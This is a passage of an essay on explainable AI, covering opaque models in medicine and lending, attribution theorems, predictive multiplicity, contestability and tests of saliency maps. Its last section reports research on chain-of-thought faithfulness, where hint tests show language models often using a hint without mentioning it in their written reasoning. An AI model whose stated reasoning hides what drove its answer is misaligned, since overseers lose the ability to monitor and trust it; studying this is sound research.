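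Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment that was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A good record in one hospital is therefore limited evidence that a system will work well in another. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sees two main problems with opacity in medicine. It can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings, and it can make it harder for doctors and machines to decide well together.

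### Other ways to reach the same goals

Maya Krishnan argues that people who demand interpretability often mistake one possible solution for the problem. She asks what they want interpretability to achieve and looks for other ways to achieve it. Buijsman describes her answers to three problems, including how to justify relying on an output and how to deal with discrimination. For the first, she appeals to reliability, as Durán and Jongsma do. For discrimination, she recommends measuring outcomes. A lender could compare approval rates for applicants of different races with similar repayment records, and adjust its network if the rates differed, without knowing how the network worked. This seems right for groups that somebody thinks to compare, but it could miss discrimination against other groups.

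Krishnan's last problem is what people should do when they disagree with the system. She suggests that knowing which inputs the system considered may be enough. A doctor who knows that a program had no access to the patient's family history, for example, can give its advice less weight. Buijsman is sceptical, because in several experiments, showing people how much each input mattered improved their decisions little or not at all. Those experiments tested importance scores rather than a plain list of inputs, so they are only indirect evidence against Krishnan's suggestion.

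Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that we should ask which decisions need explanations, whoever or whatever makes them, instead of requiring AI itself to be explainable. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing, so he thinks it would be silly to require children to be explainable in general.

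One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it would be regrettable to ban it for being opaque. He also says it cannot do harm, since the operator would have missed the same cases without it. This assumes that operators listen just as carefully when they have the program. Buijsman describes a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, and spent less time on the task. An emergency operator might likewise stop listening for signs of cardiac arrest if the program usually caught them. Doctors can also make mistakes by following a biased model.

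Robbins thinks that machine learning should not make decisions that need an explanation, such as refusing a loan. This is a stricter position than many defenders of explainability take. He argues that an explanation is useful only if somebody can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable, and that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning.

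Babic and colleagues (2026) reply that people can agree on which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to admit students on college grades and an entrance test alone, then use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. This is a good answer to Robbins, but it is not an argument for an opaque system, because with only two inputs the school could probably use a formula that applicants can read.

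### False reassurance about single patients

Some critics think that explanations of opaque medical systems can be worse than none. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. If a heat map highlights part of a lung on an X-ray of someone with suspected pneumonia, the doctor still does not know whether the network responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or a meaningless detail of the image. If the highlighted area looks sensible, she may assume that the network responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues think that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults across many cases, and that doctors should rely on thorough validation in varied populations.

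There is also evidence that heat maps often highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a study in which heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of having understood a model. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to account for the difference. A post-hoc explanation may also mislead people investigating a mistake, because it only approximates the calculation that caused the mistake. They suggest letting doctors vary the inputs and see how the output changes. This seems a better safeguard than a single heat map, because the doctor sees the system's own outputs instead of a second program's approximation of the system.

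These arguments are about post-hoc explanations, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues say that interpretable models are not their main target. The arguments show that a regulator who simply requires "an explanation" may get one that makes doctors more confident without making them more accurate. They don't show that every post-hoc method will fail.

### Whether people can explain themselves

Another common objection is that people are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that we hold machines to a double standard if we expect more transparency from them than from human decision-makers, whose reasoning nobody can properly inspect. Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that in science it can be rational to trust a person who classifies things well even though nobody can follow how she does it.

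This objection has good experimental support from psychology. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that they had asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

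In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choices they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

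These are low-stakes choices, and a loan officer working from written rules may know her reasons better than a shopper does. Still, the experiments show that people can sincerely give false accounts of why they decided something, though not that such accounts are useless. An American appeals court, as Babic and colleagues point out, reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out why she actually decided as she did. The court can do this because she had to write reasons that other people could assess. A bare score from a network gives a reviewer much less to assess.

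Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity in AI* that we ask for "justification to an extent", and for more of it when the stakes are high. On this view, the same standard for people and machines could still be demanding.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should have to be more transparent than people in some situations, including some in automated transport. One reason to agree is that we know roughly how other people go wrong. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, an error that a driving examiner would be unlikely to test for. A lender's model can also repeat a mistake with every applicant, while a careless loan officer affects only the applicants she handles.

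But these differences are reasons for more testing as well as more explanation. Developers can run a model on thousands of difficult cases, which nobody could do with a loan officer. London similarly says that a program's accuracy is easier to check and improve than a doctor's.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case against relying on accuracy alone comes from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the best predictions, but another method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death.

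The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The network had learned from the same records and probably picked up the same pattern, so the team decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

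An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 15% would die at home. Among other patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records gives patients with asthma a 5% risk. Researchers who check this against new records from the same hospital will find it accurate, however many they check, because those patients had intensive care too. But if the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the patients with asthma will lose intensive care, and 15% of them will die.

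A randomised trial would compare patients admitted in the usual way with patients admitted on the model's advice. With 10,000 patients in each group, a tenth of them with asthma, the expected deaths would be:

| | Usual admission | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 50 | 150 |
| 9,000 other patients | 900 | 900 |
| All patients | 950 | 1,050 |

A difference of 100 deaths is larger than chance would usually produce, so the researchers would probably detect the harm. With 1,000 patients in each group, they would expect 95 deaths against 105, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the model's advice also saved 100 of the other patients in the larger trial, total deaths in the two groups would be equal, and the researchers would find the harm only if they looked at patients with asthma separately. A trial can therefore reveal this kind of mistake, but it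 has to be large and well designed. Patients may also die before the mistake is found, whereas reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone.

London argues instead that the model correctly predicted who would die under the hospital's usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. If the records had described each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple system could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He recommends using a model only for the decision it has been tested on. He also warns that readable models make it tempting to treat correlations as causes. For example, a reader who knew nothing about hospitals might have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

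London seems right about what the mistake would have been. As with the barometer, a prediction that is accurate while people behave as usual may fail when they act on it. But somebody has to notice that the tested task differs from the intended one, and here people noticed because they could read a rule. The case is therefore a good argument for looking inside a model before a trial, but not for skipping the trial.

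A lender does not learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it cannot measure how often its refusals are wrong unless it lends to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. The argument that tested reliability can replace explanation is therefore weaker for loans than for diagnoses that doctors can later check.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretable models often predict as well as opaque ones. When they do, there is little reason to accept opacity. Her claim is mainly about *tabular data*, which fits in a spreadsheet with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. Part of her reasoning is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, which is called predictive multiplicity, at least one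 is probably simple.

In Rudin's best-known example, three short rules using age, sex and the number of past offences predicted whether people in Florida would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula its owner keeps secret. *How transparency changed over time* gives a 2018 competition to predict credit risk as another case where a simple model can do as well as a complicated one.

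Broader comparisons mostly support her. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues published a comparison of seven kinds of *generalised additive model* with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Such a model resembles the lender's formula, but replaces each fixed weight with a curve that people can inspect. An extra 10,000 of income can then affect the result more for a poor applicant than for a rich one. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Buijsman, who reviewed earlier studies in 2026, also says that they do not show a clear one.

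Choosing an interpretable model may still mean losing some accuracy, even on tabular data. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a large neural network pre-trained on artificial tables, beat the best earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Most of its strongest competitors were opaque too, so the result does not show how far it would beat a good interpretable model. But it suggests that opaque methods may still be improving on the kind of data where Rudin's case is strongest.

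Her case is much weaker for images, text and genetic data. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable formula with a weight for each pixel would be neither accurate nor informative. Babic and colleagues say that a simple model that matches a complex one on such data can be very hard to find, and may sometimes not exist.

How much accuracy is worth giving up to make a system understandable depends on the decision. Losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues would not accept a loss like that just to understand a system that detects irregular heartbeats. But they would accept some loss if a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, because patients should be able to know in advance how the hospital will choose between them.

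The measured loss of accuracy can also be misleading. If the hospital corrects its pneumonia model to rate patients with asthma as high-risk, the model will look less accurate on the old records, in which those patients usually survived, but it will be safer for deciding whom to send home.

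## Mathematical results on what explanations can prove

People usually want to infer something from an explanation. The refused applicant who reads "income: −2" may conclude that earning a little more would help her or, if the number looks odd, that the refusal was a mistake. Whether such conclusions follow is partly a mathematical question, and recent theorems show that several plausible ones do not.

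### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to small changes in its inputs. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is *complete* if the shares it gives to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for a given person and a baseline, such as the average output for a comparison group. It is *linear* if the shares it gives for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the shares it gives for each model.

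A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the lender uses income alone, still requires a score of 5, and compares everyone with an applicant who earns 50,000. It might use either of these models:

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 40,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 41,000 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 42,000 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 50,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The score rises steadily with income in model A, but in model B it falls until income reaches 42,000 and then rises. An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 4 in both. Since income is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference from the baseline score, 4 − 6 = −2, in both models. Yet a raise of 1,000 would increase her score in model A and lower it in model B.

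Anyone who sees only the attribution of −2 can't tell the two models apart. Someone who answers "a small raise helps" 70% of the time will be right about model A 70% of the time and about model B 30% of the time. The two figures always add up to 100%, and tossing a weighted coin would do as well without the attribution. The theorem extends this result to models with many inputs and to any rule for interpreting the attributions.

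The theorem depends on two conditions. The comparison group must include people outside the small range of changes in question, and the model must be flexible enough to change slope between the applicant and that group. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but the lender's original formula does not. Someone who knows that the formula is a weighted sum can divide income's share, −2, by the gap in income, −1, and recover the correct weight of 2. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which proves that models like B exist but not that networks trained on real loans often resemble them.

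Some methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at one point), are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. The gradient correctly distinguishes model A from model B for small changes in income, but it would mislead the applicant about a large one, since a salary of 50,000 would get her the loan in both models. It is simpler to run the model again with an income of 41,000 and compare the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

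Attributions can mislead people about the world even when they are faithful to the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give importance to some inputs that have no statistical connection with the outcome. Suppose applicants' savings predict repayment, but a bank sees only the size of each applicant's recent tax refund and their account balance, which is their savings plus the refund. If refunds are unrelated to savings and repayment, the best model subtracts the refund from the balance to recover the savings. An attribution will correctly show that the model counts a refund against the applicant, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that people with large refunds default more often.

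### Intuition as the missing step

People can conclude from an explanation that a model is wrong only if they have a view about what the model should have done. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that this view usually comes from intuition, and that people seldom acknowledge relying on it. They discuss a program that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies, which, according to LIME, relied on snow in the background. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf and can guess why it appears in photographs of wolves. But Selbst and Barocas admit that they disagreed about which animal had the snow while writing about the example, and had to look it up, so the opposite story would apparently have convinced them just as well.

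Intuition helps less with patterns that are merely strange. Doctors could tell that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, but if the model had linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, they might not have known whether to believe it. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Some patterns like this are real and others are accidents, so an employer who rejects or accepts them all will make mistakes. This is a serious limitation of intuition, because much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they chose the data, the target and the model, so that other people can judge why the rules are what they are.

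### What counts as a mistake

In their 2026 paper on contesting decisions, Freiesleben and colleagues ask what an explanation can prove even when the person's intuitions are right. They start by distinguishing three decisions. For a lender, these are:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve the applicant if she would in fact repay, and otherwise to refuse her.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if the true probability of repayment, given her true inputs, is above the lender's threshold.
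- The *actual* decision is to approve her if the model's estimate, given the inputs on record, is above that threshold.

Write *y* = 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, *x* for her true inputs, *x̃* for the recorded ones, *p* for the true probability, *p̂* for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the decisions are:

- normatively correct: *d*\* = *y*
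- epistemically correct: *d* = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, otherwise 0
- actual: *d̂* = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, otherwise 0

Suppose the threshold is 80% and 75% of people with the applicant's inputs repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect if she is one of the 75%. "Correct" here means correct by the lender's own aims. Those aims may be unfair, but the theorems do not address that.

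Freiesleben and colleagues then pair three kinds of explanation with three common intuitions. One is that very similar people should get the same decision, and a counterfactual can show that a model violates it. In a set of German credit records, their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. However, the counterfactual does not show which, and perhaps the lender should have refused the larger loan too. (The model was a poor one. It was right about 68% of test applicants, when approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

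People also expect some inputs to affect the outcome in only one direction. For example, more income should never make repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative weight, and its fit is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for somebody near the applicant. But an estimate can be wrong without making any decision wrong. In an example with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is *x*, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. For *x* above 0.5, the model's estimate is 2 − 2*x*, which falls when it should rise. At *x* = 0.6, the estimate is 80% and the true probability is 60%. Both are above the threshold for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so the lender is right to approve them all.

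The last intuition is that certain facts are sufficient grounds for a decision. Anchors, another method from Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for a short rule under which a model's output almost always stays the same, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments". Suppose the applicant knows, correctly, that the lender should approve anyone who has held the same job for ten years. The two rules conflict for people with two missed payments and ten years in a job, so the lender is probably wrong about some of them. If she has held her job for nine years, this conflict doesn't show whether her own refusal was wrong. If she has held it for ten, the job rule shows that the refusal was wrong even without the anchor.

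At best, these explanations show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. That is weak evidence about her own case, because most models make errors somewhere, but it may still be enough to get her case reviewed. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the person has the first kind. A bank that would lend someone 1,382 but not 1,344 should at least have to review the application.

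### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, wrong input values and neglected evidence. The lender's rule might have an equally accurate rival that disagrees with it about the applicant, such as:

score = 3 × income − 3 × missed payments

with the same pass mark of 5. The applicant, who earns 40,000 and has two missed payments on record, scores 12 − 6 = 6 and gets the loan. Suppose the two rules disagree about 100 of 1,000 past borrowers, and that 50 of those 100 repaid. If the rules make the same 50 mistakes about the other 900, each makes 100 mistakes in all, and both are 90% accurate.

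Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He worried that such models would give conflicting explanations. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examines their conflicting predictions about people. In one example, 100 people are split into four groups of 25: those with only the first of two features, only the second, both, and neither. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one feature. No weighted sum of the features with a cutoff can classify all four groups correctly, but four different ones each classify three groups correctly and get a different group wrong. All four rules are therefore 75% accurate, and each person gets a wrong prediction from one of them.

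They propose two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, which is 100% in this example. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. Here it is 50%, because any two of the rules disagree about two groups.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree about more people than the total number of mistakes they make. A model that is wrong about 10% of people and a rival that is wrong about 11% can disagree about at most 21%. Models with similar accuracy can still disagree often in practice. Using data on people whom the COMPAS program had scored for their risk of reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a rival only one percentage point less accurate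 than their best model that changed the prediction for over 17% of people. Across all such rivals, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen.

Two models can also give everyone the same yes-or-no answer and still assign someone different levels of risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge this person very different rates depending on which model it used. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that such disagreement is greatest near the pass mark and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

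Nobody can list every competing model when the models are complex. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that it can be enough to do something simpler, which is to retrain the model with different random starting points, settings or samples of the data and count how often the results disagree about each person. They want developers to give this information to the organisations that use the model, so that staff can look more closely at the people about whom the results disagree.

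Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a count sets a minimum for the probability of error. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If the epistemically correct decision is to approve her, 70 models are wrong, and if it is to refuse her, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

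The proof assumes that her recorded inputs are accurate and that the lender's model is a random draw from the same process as its rivals. A lawyer who searched for a rule that approved his client would therefore prove very little, since almost any borderline applicant could find one. The lender must also have no good reason to prefer its own model. It may have one in the example with 1,000 borrowers. Its rule turns away 50 people who would repay, while the rival lends to 50 who default, and a bank may reasonably consider a default the worse mistake.

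Even when the assumptions hold, the 30% describes the lender's way of making models and does not show that this refusal was wrong, since the 70 models that agree with it may be right. The disagreement seems a better reason to have a person examine the application than to approve it. Agreement would not prove a decision correct either, because 100 models trained on the same misleading records could all make the same mistake.

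Multiplicity can also be useful, because a developer may be able to switch to a model that discriminates less without giving up accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions methods that search for such models.

### Wrong records and neglected evidence

A wrong record is usually much stronger evidence. If the applicant missed only one payment, her corrected score is 5 and the lender should have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the lender's model gives the epistemically correct decision when its inputs are right. This assumption is strong, but a lender can hardly reject it while using the model to refuse people. Even if the formula is flawed, the corrected record shows that the lender did not apply its own rule to her.

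To use this kind of evidence, she needs to see the recorded inputs and find out what the model would do with the correct ones. She can work this out herself from the lender's formula, but if the model is a network, she would need to run it or have the lender run it for her.

Neglected evidence is true information that the model has no input for and that would change the epistemically correct decision if the lender considered it. Examples might include the doctor's letter explaining that the applicant missed both payments while in hospital, or the drafts a student produces to show that she wrote her own essay. The lender has no model for doctors' letters, so it cannot simply recalculate. The applicant has to argue that the letter raises her chance of repaying above the threshold, and she and the lender may have to negotiate.

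Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities both with and without the extra evidence. Even then, it does not hold at every threshold, because the proof gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is appropriate only for a threshold of 50%.

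A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment has 100 applicants, 85 of whom would repay. Without further evidence, it approves them all and makes 15 mistakes. If the applicants' letters divide them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 of whom 35 would repay, the second group's chance of repaying is 70%. The lender therefore refuses all 50 in that group and makes 35 mistakes.

The lender is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 80% makes sense if one default is as bad as four wrongful refusals. On that scale, the 15 defaults count as 60 and the 35 wrongful refusals as 35. The principle therefore still holds if it is about how bad mistakes are for the lender rather than how many there are. More evidence helps the lender on average, but it need not help applicants. Here, 35 people who would have repaid now lose their loans.

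### Which failures a counterfactual reveals

To study contestation, Huang and Grote list ways a fully automated decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal each one to a layperson.

Counterfactuals can be strong evidence of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to justify a demand for review. Other counterfactuals are only part of the case. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have learned from a counterfactual that a better personality test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his result reflected his illness and that the illness did not matter for the job.

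The applicant also has to get the right counterfactual. Being white might not have helped someone, nor being a man, but being a white man might have. Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking every combination of changes. With one alternative for each characteristic, three characteristics give 7 combinations and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one, such as "if you had had a PhD", which may be true but doesn't help the applicant contest the decision.

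A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. The link between diet and fatigue makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him good grounds to object, provided he knows enough medicine to see why the link doesn't apply to him.

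Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in records. In another of their imagined cases, Aisha cannot get a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She will discover this only if the counterfactual she receives happens to mention that ratio. It would be easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual chosen by the institution is not enough, and propose letting people query the model several times with questions they choose. Behm could have asked about his test result and then about his race. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access so that people can test corrected inputs. These queries avoid the problem with attributions, because an applicant who asks about an income of 41,000 learns directly whether her score would rise or fall. She still learns only what the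 model would do, and needs other grounds to argue that it should have done something else.

The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who could ask enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. If the answers included scores, three well-chosen questions would reveal the lender's entire two-input formula to anyone who knew it was a weighted sum. People then have to choose their questions well, but they may not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. A case worker who heard about Behm's illness could have told him to ask about the personality test first.

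## Technical tests of whether explanations match the system

The theorems show what some explanations cannot guarantee, but not how well particular methods work on real networks. Testing that is difficult because researchers usually don't know what a network relies on, so they have no right answer to check an explanation against. They often get around this by scrambling the network or training it to depend on a cue they chose, which gives them part of the right answer in advance.

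### Scrambling the network

A saliency map for a photograph of a bird should change if the network loses what it has learned about birds. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps at each step. Maps based on the plain gradient changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

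With some other methods, the pixel values in the maps soon lost any correlation with the originals when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. But the outline of the bird was still visible, so a person looking at the map might not have noticed anything wrong.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. Adebayo and colleagues also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, and found the two very similar. A map can therefore look sensible just because it outlines the object a person would look at.

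Later work made these checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained more than one object, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed the modified check. Perhaps it had failed before partly because the original images gave it little else to highlight. A method that fails the check may still be useful for some tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps made of random noise easily get high scores, so a useless method may pass.

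### Planting a misleading cue

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that their program relied on a word in message headers, which suggests that explanations can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the training images of one class only. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image of a child before puberty got a tag reading "MGH". They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

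They then scored how closely each saliency map resembled a map that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical and 0.5 to 0.7 meaning moderately similar. For tagged hand X-rays, three methods scored about 0.66 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. An engineer who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore have used the maps to confirm it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

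The maps also gave false positives. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to a normal network that ignored the tag, the maps still resembled a map of the tag alone, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. Of the four methods, Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag and the most likely to highlight it wrongly. This is to be expected, since it mostly picks out edges and a printed tag has sharp ones.

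An engineer who suspects nothing may look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps for these images could not conclusively show that anything was wrong. Their scores are slightly more favorable to the methods than this suggests, because for three of the four methods, the maps of the normal network and the defective one were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39 for hands). But an engineer usually has no normal copy of the network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

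*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure for the same situation and concluded that some methods may work after all, so the result depends partly on the scoring. It may also depend on the data, since Ribeiro and colleagues' misleading cue was a readable word that appeared in many of the messages they would naturally inspect, a much easier case than a blurred background.

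### When methods disagree

Another test, which needs no tampering, compares how different methods explain the same prediction. If the explanations differ, at least one of them might be wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six methods on models trained on four datasets. For a network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. With news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. With images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed on 95% of the most important regions of a picture, but two gradient-based methods' rankings of individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

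These figures seem damning, but methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The lender's formula was 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, and the refused applicant had an income of 4 and two missed payments, against averages of 5 and 1. Three common methods give:

| Method | Income | Missed payments | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | −3 | The effect of one more unit |
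| Gradient × input | +8 | −6 | The contribution to her score, counting from zero |
| SHAP | −2 | −3 | The difference from the average applicant |

The methods disagree about whether income counted for or against her and about which input mattered more, but every number is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity from the same baseline.

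People who read explanations may not know that different methods can give different results, and some treat the methods as interchangeable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared two methods, SHAP and LIME, in a credit-risk project. They shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but the input LIME ranked first, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reported only the main factor would therefore give a different one depending on which method it used.

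Even a single method can give unstable numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a fixed model when one input was given as an exact number and when it was given as a range. In some settings, SHAP's attributions changed greatly for up to 94% of cases although the predicted class stayed the same. The changes mainly affected the size of the attributions rather than which input ranked first, so an applicant told only the most important factor would often have noticed no difference.

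People can also deliberately make the explanation methods SHAP and LIME hide a model's reliance on discriminatory factors, according to research reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026).

### Language models that state their reasons

Language models are networks trained on large amounts of text, and they can write out their reasons in ordinary sentences. Many produce a *chain of thought*, a series of written steps before the final answer. This text is itself an output of the network and may leave out or misstate what led to the answer, even though it looks like an explanation and requires no separate method to produce.

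Researchers usually use a hint test to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The score is the share of these changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint.

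In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size made little difference, and the kind of hint mattered more. The reasoning mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

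Both studies found that models often use a hint without mentioning it, but the difference between 25% and 70% does not measure how much models improved. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's, nearly double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A second way of judging Young's own data gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so the exact percentages mean little.

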